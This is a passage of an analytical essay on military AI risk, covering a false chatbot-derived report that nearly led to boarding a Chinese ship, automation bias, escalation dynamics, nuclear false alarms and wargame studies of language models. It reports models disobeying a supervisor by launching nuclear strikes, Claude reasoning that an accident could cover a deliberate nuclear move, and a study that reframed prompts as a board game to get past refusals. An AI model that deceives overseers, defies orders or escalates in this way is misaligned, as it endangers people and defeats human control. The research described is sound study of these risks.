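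CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot check how wrong the report was. CNN also could not learn whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may matter little, because Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN. US Central Command did not immediately answer a request from AFP, according to the news agency's story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Later that day the Pentagon defended its verification of intelligence as rigorous, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026).

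If CNN's account is right, the analyst was the first person who could have caught the error. TechRadar notes that the analyst may not have known that the chatbot had added an interpretation. The people who received the report could have asked where its central claim came from, but apparently nobody did until aircraft were in the air. The standard format probably made them less likely to ask, since readers expect such a document to reflect an analyst's judgement. The officials who eventually asked had access to the underlying intelligence and enough time to read it.

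The reason they looked is not public. A rule may have required a closer review before any boarding, in which case scrutiny rose with the stakes, as it should under good calibration, or one officer may simply have been suspicious, in which case the United States was lucky. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before acting on it. That makes luck somewhat more plausible, though individual commands may have their own rules.

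Danzig's side can point out that many humans were in this loop and most of them passed the error along. But one incident cannot show how often people catch such errors. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports one source as saying that this kind of false output had occurred before in the intelligence community, but nobody has published how many cases there were or when someone noticed them. Some errors would be very hard to count. If a chatbot wrongly cleared a ship carrying weapons parts, no boarding party would set out and nobody would have a reason to reread the report.

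The Maritime Executive calls the outcome merely a misuse of resources, because officials caught the mistake in time. Accepting a few wasted flights in return for faster intelligence is reasonable only if officials can be relied on to catch the next mistake as well.

### Automation bias

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. In severe cases, people follow the system even when they have evidence against it. They may fail to act because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission) or follow a wrong instruction (an error of commission). The analyst who passed on the chatbot's conclusion made an error of commission. A sailor who missed a cutter's distress signal because the drone had not flagged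 it would make an error of omission.

People can trust even simple software too much. A faulty accounting system led the British Post Office to wrongly prosecute 736 of its local managers, because officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the computer was wrong.

Trusting a reliable machine is sensible most of the time. If one in 1,000 of the drone's proposals is wrong, a supervisor who approves them all will be right 99.9 percent of the time. He may go years without a visible mistake, and his superiors may rate him highly even though he isn't checking the proposals.

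CSET's evidence consists of case studies from driving, aviation and air defence. US road safety regulators examined nearly 1,000 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance software and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. Knowing the product well does not always prevent overreliance. In 2016 Tesla's own president drove past his exits while testing the software because he was absorbed in emails and calls. These cases show that overreliance can contribute to deaths, but not how common it is, because CSET chose cases in which something had gone wrong.

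In an experiment reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so a trained gunner under attack might behave differently.

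If the pattern holds in armed forces, the Pentagon may have moved many people into the worst part of the curve by introducing chatbots widely and quickly. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that younger analysts, who are used to these tools, may trust them more readily. That fits the experiment if people learn little about a chatbot's errors from using it every day.

Wrong assumptions about how people will respond can also make a risk estimate inaccurate before anyone uses the system. Boeing classified the hazards of new flight software on its 737 Max based partly on assumptions about how pilots would respond if the software activated when it should not. Two flights crashed, killing 346 people, and a third narrowly avoided crashing. US investigators found that the pilots' responses on all three flights did not match Boeing's assumptions. A navy that rates its drone as low risk because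 a sailor approves each shot makes a similar assumption about the sailor.

### Patriot and Aegis

CSET's most useful military evidence is its comparison of two air defence systems with similar capabilities, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. In each, operators can identify a radar track by hand, let the system identify it and propose targets, or let the system fire while a person watches and can stop it. Any difference in how the Army and Navy supervise these systems therefore probably comes mostly from the services themselves.

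The Army preferred speed, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot. Critics said its training relied on rote drills instead of judgement. Operators also trusted the Patriot because of its reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, even though it had failed to stop the Scud in Saudi Arabia. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in Iraq and blamed the 2003 shootdowns of friendly aircraft on a series of human and machine failures, including displays, software and operating rules that did not suit the mission. An operator had approved the shot at the British aircraft, so human approval did not prevent that shootdown.

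The Navy relied more on its sailors than on automation. Several trained people help identify each track on an Aegis ship, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Yet in July 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They might not have shot down the airliner if they had trusted the system more. At the time, they were fighting Iranian vessels and had warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another US ship, USS Stark, the year before.

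A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may malfunction, and advises sending aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But if there is no time for that and the contact has not replied correctly, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This shows that distrusting a machine does not necessarily make a crew cautious. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned.

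The comparison does not show which service has the safer approach. Each has had very few fatal errors, and the study gives no accident rates. Fast ballistic missiles, a main reason for the Patriot's automatic default, also leave much less time for human judgement than a single airliner does.

### When a person adds errors

A supervisor who can overrule a machine in either direction will correct some of its mistakes and introduce new ones. Let e be the share of the machine's classifications that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the supervisor corrects, and f the share of correct classifications that the supervisor overturns. Supervision reduces the total number of errors only if ec > (1 − e)f.

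A machine might misclassify 10 of every 1,000 ships. If its supervisor corrects half of those errors but overturns 1 percent of the 990 correct classifications, he removes 5 errors and adds about 10. He reduces the total only if he overturns fewer than about 1 in 200 of the correct classifications. If the machine made a tenth as many errors and he still corrected half of them, that limit would fall to about 1 in 2,000. A supervisor can therefore become less useful as the machine improves, even if his skill stays the same.

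The value of human supervision depends largely on what the supervisor has the power to do. A supervisor who can only veto shots cannot cause a wrong one, but he can mistakenly stop the drone from firing at real attackers. In peacetime that mistake might leave the navy with a damaged boat, whereas a wrong shot at a cutter might start a crisis, so even an overcautious supervisor is worth having. On a ship under missile attack, a mistaken veto could get the crew killed. The Vincennes crew had the power to start an attack even when the machine's reading contradicted their decision, while the officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship used a veto.

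### What limits a supervisor

A veto is useful only if the person holding it has time to consider each target. Central Command said it struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That pace alone does not show that the checks were poor. If 20 officers were approving targets at any moment, each could have spent almost half an hour on every target, and planners probably chose many of the targets before the campaign began. But if a commander demands twice as many targets from the same officers in the same period, they have half as long to check each one. Kahn and her co-authors say time pressure, workload and stress all affect automation bias, but they did not study these factors.

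The person also needs information that did not come from the machine, which is why Danzig has doubts about humans in the loop. The American aircrew who steered a missile away from a steeple in 1999 could see the steeple. The crew of USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, had much less information in December 2024. According to The Washington Times (2025), they fired two missiles as US Navy F-18s returned from attacking Houthi targets in Yemen, and shot down one of the jets. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the data link between the ships and jets had suffered regular outages for weeks. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had also failed repeatedly, and the strike group had done almost nothing about it. Navy investigators considered the shootdown preventable. Repairing the equipment would probably have done more to prevent it than adding another officer to look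 at the same faulty information.

The same problem could arise in decisions about nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers broadly agree, though without a binding commitment, that people should decide whether to use these weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* cautions that this consensus draws attention away from AI in the sensors and intelligence systems that inform such decisions. A president could keep full authority over the weapons and still have false confidence in the systems' output.

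The number of answers also limits human supervision. Users of GenAI.mil entered tens of millions of prompts in its first five months. If there were 20 million, checking each answer for five minutes would have taken about 2,000 people working full time throughout that period. An armed force therefore has to choose which answers to check, and the obvious time to check one is when someone is about to use it to justify force. Officials caught the error about the Chinese ship at roughly that point. But waiting that long is risky, because momentum towards using force has already built up and little time is left.

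Supervisors also lose skills they rarely use. Automation has made flying safer, but it gives pilots fewer chances to practise handling the emergencies in which they must take over. CSET cites this concern in discussing the 2009 Air France crash. Similarly, a sailor who has approved 5,000 good proposals may have had little practice at rejecting bad ones.

According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, one of CNN's sources said the military lacks proper instructions on how a human supervisor should prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire. This gap is more serious than a shortage of people, because a commander can assign a supervisor to every system without telling any of them what to look for.

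### Labels, second sources, training and delay

Labelling intelligence that comes from AI would take little effort. Officials discovered the chatbot's role in the ship report only when they looked closely. With a line at the top, every reader could have known that software had identified the cargo. But if most reports soon involve AI, a general label will not separate the dangerous ones from those in which a chatbot corrected the grammar. A better label would mark the specific claims that came from the software. The ship report needed a warning about the cargo's identification, but not about the formatting, which AI also did.

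Readers may ignore labels too. After regulators criticised Tesla, it recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added more prominent alerts. Regulators opened another investigation four months later, and Kahn and her colleagues say it is unclear whether the changes worked.

A second source is stronger protection if it is independent. Suppose two AI systems are each wrong about 1 ship in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same ship only once in 10,000. If half of one system's errors also appear in the other, both will be wrong once in 200, and an officer who sees them agree will be far too confident. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* includes an opinion writer's prediction that US agencies will rely on the same underlying models and overlapping data, so many reports could agree because they share one mistake.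 Human analysts can also lose their independence, for example if two of them read the chatbot's answer before looking at the manifest. The second analyst should read the original intelligence and write down a conclusion before seeing the machine's.

Training should help if overreliance is worst among people who know a little, and CSET recommends qualification standards for users. Clark's *The Dangers of Overreliance* (2025) warned about overreliance before the ship incident. Clark, a former intelligence officer in special operations units, created a data literacy curriculum in 2021 that became the most widely adopted in the US Army. But the Pentagon has few people to teach its own guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a 14 October review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies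 for Congress. The Pentagon authorised ten posts in 2023 for the division that helps manage training in the guidelines. By February 2026 it had filled three, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

The GAO also surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

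Exercises could do more than lectures. A navy could insert false proposals into the drone's training runs, often enough that sailors expected them, and count how many each sailor caught. If its sailors caught 150 out of 200, the navy would know their catch rate to within about 6 percentage points. It could then treat supervision as a setting with a measured effect, as calibration requires. The result would still apply only to the kinds of error the instructors included, and sailors might do worse when tired or under fire.

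Limiting tempo means making people wait before they act on a machine's conclusion. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, reports Shen Yi of Fudan University's view that it is dangerous to put speed before verification. The outlet has an obvious interest in criticising the US military, but the point is sound. US officials reply that they must not be slower than China in a war. Both can be right, depending on the decision. A missile may arrive before anyone finishes a second check, but a cargo ship sailing at 14 knots covers only 84 nautical miles in six hours, and a navy can still find it unless it is about to enter a port or another country's waters. Requiring someone to read the original intelligence before any boarding would therefore do little harm in most cases, and a commander could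 waive the rule in the rest.

### Responsibility without control

The Maritime Executive notes that companies using AI stress that the person who delivers the work remains accountable for it. Accountability can reduce risk, because an analyst who expects to answer for a false report has a reason to check it. If the analyst lacks the time, original sources or skill to do so, accountability only determines who is punished for the error.

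Blaming an individual can also leave the cause in place. David Zipper, a transport researcher whom Kahn and her co-authors quote, criticizes the claim that human error causes 94 percent of American road crashes for implying that only the person who erred could have prevented them. If Special Operations Command disciplined the analyst and changed nothing else, the next false report would still reach commanders in the same trusted format, with no common rule for checking it.

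A supervisor who adds nothing can even make a weapon more dangerous, because the weapon then looks safer than it is. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the Pentagon's senior review because a person selects their targets. If that person approves whatever the software proposes, the weapon is autonomous in practice but has avoided the review. Officials could narrow this gap by exempting only weapons whose operators have caught a set share of planted errors in realistic tests.

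## How an accident or error turns into escalation

If nobody catches a bad proposal, the patrol drone fires on the rival's cutter. Before that shot can widen a conflict, the rival's government must learn of it, decide who caused it, judge what they meant by it and choose a response. The drone's owner must then go through the same steps with that response. AI can affect every step, sometimes for the better.

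### From the shot to the response

The cutter's crew will notice the shot at once, but the drone's owner may not know what its boat has done, and so may be unable to explain it or apologise quickly. Remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the link is working, according to a Breaking Defense (2024) article on a wargame about a future crisis in the South China Sea.

A warning system can also report an attack that never took place. In their *Introduction* to a collection of papers in the Texas National Security Review, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) point out that armed forces have an incentive to corrupt the data their enemies collect. Nuclear crises are also so rare that developers may have to train software on simulated ones, which adds to the risk of a wrong assessment.

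A rival can trace a shell to the drone that fired it, but it also needs to know whether a commander, a hacker or a software fault caused the shot. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that it is hard to signal that a software failure was an accident, and that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. The drone's owner could put a sailor on trial for firing without orders, but after a software fault it has only logs to show, and the rival may suspect it of editing them.

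People misread each other's intentions even when they control their own weapons. In a Pentagon exercise, *Amphibious Warfare Simulation* (2014), the Chinese side moved its DF-31 nuclear missiles out of their garrison to keep them safe. The American side mistook this for a show of resolve and sent ballistic missile submarines out of port. China later moved its own submarines as a signal to the Americans, but American intelligence missed the move.

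Armed forces use some satellites and communications networks for both conventional and nuclear operations. Trinkunas and Lin warn that a state could mistake an attack on its conventional forces' satellites for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. A rival may also look for a deliberate signal in an autonomous weapon's actions when nobody intended one.

Speed matters most when the rival responds. If its own boats return fire automatically, the exchange may be over before either government hears of it. Trinkunas and Lin say that even when people decide, time pressure leads them to rely more on mental shortcuts and less on careful analysis. However, Horowitz argues that software could also give leaders more time by recognising a missile launch sooner. If it cut the time needed to confirm a launch from five minutes to one, a president would have four more minutes to think, unless the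 armed forces used that time to act sooner.

### When an exchange grows and when it fades

A simple model illustrates how automatic responses can build on each other. Suppose the first act has a strength of 1. Side B's system responds to each act with b times the strength, and side A's system responds to B with a times the strength. After each side has responded once, the strength is ab, and after n rounds it is (ab)ⁿ. The exchange grows if ab is above 1 and fades if ab is below 1.

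If both systems respond with 1.2 times the strength of the act they are answering, the tenth response is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as strong as the first act. If both respond with 0.9 times the strength, the tenth response is only about 0.35 times as strong as the first act. This fading exchange can still do a lot of damage, since the first act and the ten responses add up to almost 7 times the strength of the first act, compared with about 32 times in the growing exchange.

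This can happen even if neither side wants escalation. If both intend to respond in kind but overestimate each other's acts by 20 percent, each responds at 1.2 times the other's actual act. One side can still stop the growth by itself. If A responds at 1.2 times, the exchange fades as long as B responds at less than about 0.83 times.

Suppose the two systems respond every six seconds, so that ten responses take a minute. After the fourth response, with the strength at about 2.1, a rule forces both systems to wait an hour for human approval. If the officers leave the settings alone, the tenth response still reaches 6.2, but an hour later. If they lower both ratios to 0.9, it reaches about 1.1. If they are angry and raise the ratios to 1.5, it reaches almost 24.

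The pause therefore helps only if people use it to choose a milder response. In the model, one side could impose the pause alone, because each system acts only in response to the other. But a real rival might use the pause to strike again, and a ship under missile attack cannot wait an hour. The model also treats the strength of a response as rising smoothly, although the first death may matter more than the loss of ten empty boats.

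### RAND's wargame

That is roughly what happened in a wargame reported in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Yuna Wong, the lead author, describes the scenario in the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China dominated its region, while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All of them had AI and autonomous systems. Wong and her colleagues wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could also escalate a conflict at machine speed.

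The players had thought that robots might destroy only each other and that nobody would care. Instead, the machines escalated the fighting in ways the players did not expect and could not manage, until people died. Wong says "it was a different game after that". RAND attributes inadvertent escalation in the game to the speed of the autonomous systems. The term fits in one respect, because the players chose how much autonomy to allow without foreseeing where it would lead.

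The players also used those autonomy settings to signal resolve. This conflicts with calibration, in which a commander reduces autonomy when a mistake could start a war. A commander who wants to look determined may increase it instead. A rival cannot see the setting directly, so it may miss the signal and notice only that the boats have become quicker to fire.

RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly those of de-escalation. For example, if the cutter's crew turned away to show that they did not want a fight, the drone might classify the turn as a manoeuvre to get a better shot.

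RAND calls the work exploratory, and one game cannot show how often such escalation would occur. There was no matching game in which people controlled every weapon, so it is also hard to separate the effect of autonomy from that of the scenario. The game is better evidence that experienced planners could overlook a danger than that the danger is large. Wong's account is also somewhat reassuring, because the deaths raised tensions in a way that the earlier loss of machines apparently had not. Uncrewed boats might therefore give governments more room to back down before anyone has died.

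### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Nuclear warning systems have produced false alarms. On 9 November 1979, training data caused American computers to show a Soviet attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the radars and satellites that would have detected the missiles and found that none had. The alarm was over within minutes.

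On 3 June 1980, American displays showed 2 incoming missiles, then more than 200, and the numbers kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors had detected no missiles. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip, which had put 2s in place of zeros in routine test messages. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

The Soviet false alarm happened on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people. Satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the warning. That may overstate Petrov's role, because the decision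 to retaliate was not his, and his superiors could still have waited for ground radars to confirm the attack.

None of the three alarms led to war, largely because people had reasons to doubt them. Other sensors disagreed with the computers in 1979 and 1980, the 1980 figures made no sense, and the attack reported in 1983 was implausibly small. Trinkunas and Lin cite a closer call from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which Sagan describes in *The Limits of Safety*. A bear set off an intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, announcing that war had begun. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

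AI could weaken these safeguards. Horowitz worries that an armed force that fully trusted its warning software might reduce the number of watch officers or remove them from the process, and that any who remained might defer to the software. Software that combines all sensor readings into one picture could also hide disagreements between sensors. An AI system might make a more convincing mistake than the faulty chip did, just as the false report about the Chinese ship looked like ordinary intelligence.

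Three harmless alarms are weak evidence that the risk of nuclear war was low. Even if each had had a 50 percent chance of causing one, there would have been a 1 in 8 chance of avoiding war all three times. There is also a selection effect, because a nuclear war might have left nobody to study the record. Historians would therefore probably find no nuclear war in it whether the danger had been large or small.

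How each alarm ended is more informative than the number of alarms. In 1979 and 1980, several independent checks worked and no president had to decide whether to retaliate. This is good evidence that the warning system can withstand a single faulty computer or chip. Stopping the 1983 alarm depended more on one man's judgement, and the mistake at Volk Field came within minutes of putting nuclear weapons in the air. None of these alarms shows what would happen if several sources were wrong at once during a war.

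According to Horowitz, adding complex software such as AI to nuclear systems is inherently risky if luck prevented an accidental nuclear war, but armed forces may be able to manage the new risks through planning and training if those prevented it. The alarms suggest that luck and preparation both played a part.

### Whether wars start by accident

Sceptics think accidents seldom matter much, because leaders go to war only over things they want to fight about. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that no wars are accidental, although their length and cost often surprise the governments that start them. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons. The missile killed no one, and Pakistan protested but did not fire back.

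Leaders may hold back even when they think an act was deliberate. Iran did not go to war with the United States after USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, although many Iranian leaders believed the attack was deliberate. Some historians think this belief helped persuade them to accept a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later.

Technology also seems to matter less than politics. RAND research for the US Air Force found that individual technologies typically enable a failure of deterrence rather than cause it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon.

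Part of this dispute is about what counts as an accidental war. If a war is accidental only when nobody decides to fight, almost no war qualifies, because governments nearly always make a decision at some point. But an accident can change what they decide. In 1898 an explosion, probably accidental, sank the American battleship Maine in Havana harbour. Many Americans blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war within about ten weeks. Many Americans had already wanted to intervene in Cuba, but without the explosion the war might have come later or not at all.

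The German bombs that fell on London by mistake in 1940 are a stronger example of accidental escalation, and they fell during a war. The sceptics may therefore be right that an isolated shot in peacetime is unlikely to escalate, but they may underestimate the risk from the same shot during a blockade.

Their argument also assumes that leaders know an event was an accident, or at least have time to consider the possibility. A president who wants peace may still retaliate if he believes that hundreds of missiles are on their way. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, lists overconfidence and the illusion of validity (too much faith in one's own judgement) among the biases that undermine the assumption that leaders are rational. She is especially concerned about new nuclear powers whose rulers face few institutional limits. Such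 a ruler might misread a rival's move and be certain that he had understood it.

Even if accidents rarely start wars, many small risks can add up. Suppose two rivals have 20 serious accidents a year, and each accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war. The chance of at least one war over twenty years is then about one in three. RAND, in its research for the Air Force, also warns that deterrence is most likely to fail when several technologies together worsen older sources of conflict.

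### Why some states have less time to wait

The papers in the Texas National Security Review concern strategic stability, a condition in which rivals feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Horowitz thinks AI's effect on it depends mainly on how confident states are in their second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that fears losing all its weapons in the first half hour has a reason to respond to a warning at once, and perhaps to let software respond for it, while one that is sure its submarines would survive can wait for more evidence.

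Horowitz suggests that North Korea and Pakistan might find automation more tempting than the United States does. Autocratic leaders may also want automation because they often distrust their own soldiers. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter to pass authority over nuclear weapons to local commanders if it detected an attack and the General Staff did not respond. Accounts differ on whether it was ever fully deployed.

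AI could also make states less secure by helping rivals find their hidden weapons. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher quoted by the World Economic Forum (2018), said that new AI capabilities might make people "think they're going to lose if they hesitate". Horowitz doubts that tracking alone would be enough for a disarming strike. A mobile missile launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour would move almost 7 kilometres in the ten minutes a weapon took to reach it. Trinkunas and Lin add that defenders could feed false data to an attacker's sensors. But a government that feared such tracking might shorten its response time even if the tracking did not work.

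Horowitz expects people to trust new software too much at first, too little after some failures, and eventually about as much as its performance warrants. Either error could lead to escalation. An officer who trusts the software too much may believe a false alarm, while one who trusts it too little may ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. Horowitz thinks slightly too much distrust may be useful in missile warning, to counter automation bias.

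He also says there is too little evidence to settle whether AI makes nuclear war more likely. Trinkunas and Lin describe the contributors to the collection as generally pessimistic about the short to medium term. They note, however, that cyber operations, hypersonic missiles and precision weapons had not led to nuclear escalation in Ukraine. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal and could wait to see what each attack meant, but a smaller nuclear power in the same position might not have felt able to wait.

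## What language models do in simulated crises

A government that has time to wait before responding to a crisis may ask a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, what to do. Suppose an officer does this just after the cutter's government learns of the patrol drone's shot. If the model recommends more force than she would have chosen, and she follows its advice, the conflict grows even though nothing has malfunctioned. The extra force would be an unintended effect of consulting the model, because she only wanted help thinking.

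Even for nuclear weapons, AI advice is a more realistic worry than AI control. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control decisions to use these weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, accepts that nobody is giving chatbots launch authority, but he expects armed forces to use AI soon in combat decisions below that level.

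In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf language models lead eight invented nations. Over 14 simulated days, the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a war, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that all five showed some escalation, even from neutral starting conditions. In rare cases, they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that these models sometimes disobeyed a supervisor's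 orders by launching nuclear strikes, and that better reasoning did not prevent this.

### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports 21 games played by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. In each game, the two players led invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and fear of a first strike. Nine games had no announced deadline, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

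Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but gave the models only verbal descriptions. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

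In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached a score of 450, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use (strikes with smaller weapons on military targets). Some of those games may have involved no nuclear strike, because two of the actions above 450 are only threats. In 16 games, at least one side reached 850, a threat against major cities. Three games ended in all-out nuclear attack. After a nuclear-level action, including a threat, the opponent de-escalated 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing.

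Deadlines seemed to affect GPT-5.2 a great deal. Its highest action in a typical game rose from moving nuclear weapons forward (175) without a deadline to between a threat against cities and a final warning (900) with one. Against the other two models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one. If those six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, the chance of all six being in games with deadlines would have been about 3 percent. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one of them, the model was told that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation, which could cause escalation even without a deadline.

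The games also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident was told that it was unintended. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games. Accidents caused two of the three all-out attacks, and Gemini ordered the other deliberately. In one of the accidental attacks, GPT-5.2 had chosen several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

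A model could publicly admit an accident, but it could also exploit one. Payne quotes Claude reasoning that its opponent would not know Claude's escalation had been accidental, which could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. If the drone's owner asked a model for advice after the shot at the cutter, similar reasoning could lead it to recommend keeping quiet about the fault. That might seem clever in a game, but the owner would lose the best chance of persuading the rival that nobody had ordered the shot.

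### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and his co-authors, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, published their benchmark in August 2026. Two experts in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, the model advises a nuclear-armed state in a crisis and must recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The other 75 cover arms control, stopping other states' nuclear programmes and whether to build nuclear weapons.

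The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which state the model advised and adding sentences. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, with the options in random order, and collected 380,560 responses. They did not define correct answers. For the crisis scenarios, the main score is the share of responses that recommend threatening or using nuclear weapons.

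That share ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Almost all of these responses were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 percent of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could therefore ask the same model the same question and get very different advice.

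On average, the models recommended a nuclear option in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea but only about 10 percent when advising the United States. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an earlier foreign policy test in which models were instead most aggressive when playing the United States. Jensen and his colleagues caution that some of these differences may be appropriate, since states have different nuclear policies. Three of the eight models recommended a nuclear option significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when added sentences said the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike.

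### Why the results differ

Part of the gap between nuclear use in 95 percent of games and in under 2 percent of answers comes from counting different things. The headline of Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) reads like a share of decisions, but Payne's figure is a share of games. His games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 choices across the two sides. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. A 9 percent chance would produce it in 95 percent of games. Similarly, a model that seldom recommends a strike may still recommend one during a long crisis if officers keep consulting it.

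The rules explain more of the gap. Escalation won territory in Payne's games, and several scenarios included warnings that backing down would bring disaster. In the benchmark, a model lost nothing by recommending no escalation. In both studies, models would threaten nuclear force, and they differed greatly from one another. In Payne's games the models usually stopped just short of all-out war, while in the benchmark they stopped just short of any nuclear use.

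A third study shows how much the rules can change the result. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise the only state with nuclear weapons in the last round of a contest whose earlier rounds were set in advance. A launch guaranteed victory, the rival could not retaliate, and the prompt never mentioned civilians. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly. All three studies tested GPT-5.2.

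| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | Reached 450 or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a nuclear power for 12 to 20 turns | Reached 450 or higher in every game |
| Touchent, in English | Advise a state that is already certain to win | Launched in all 30 runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a crisis | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of responses |

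Small changes to a prompt can also affect whether a model launches. When its side was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 percent. When it was told to write the analysis in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37 percent. An armed force might well require a model to show its reasoning as a precaution, without suspecting that the instruction could change the model's advice. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of the language.

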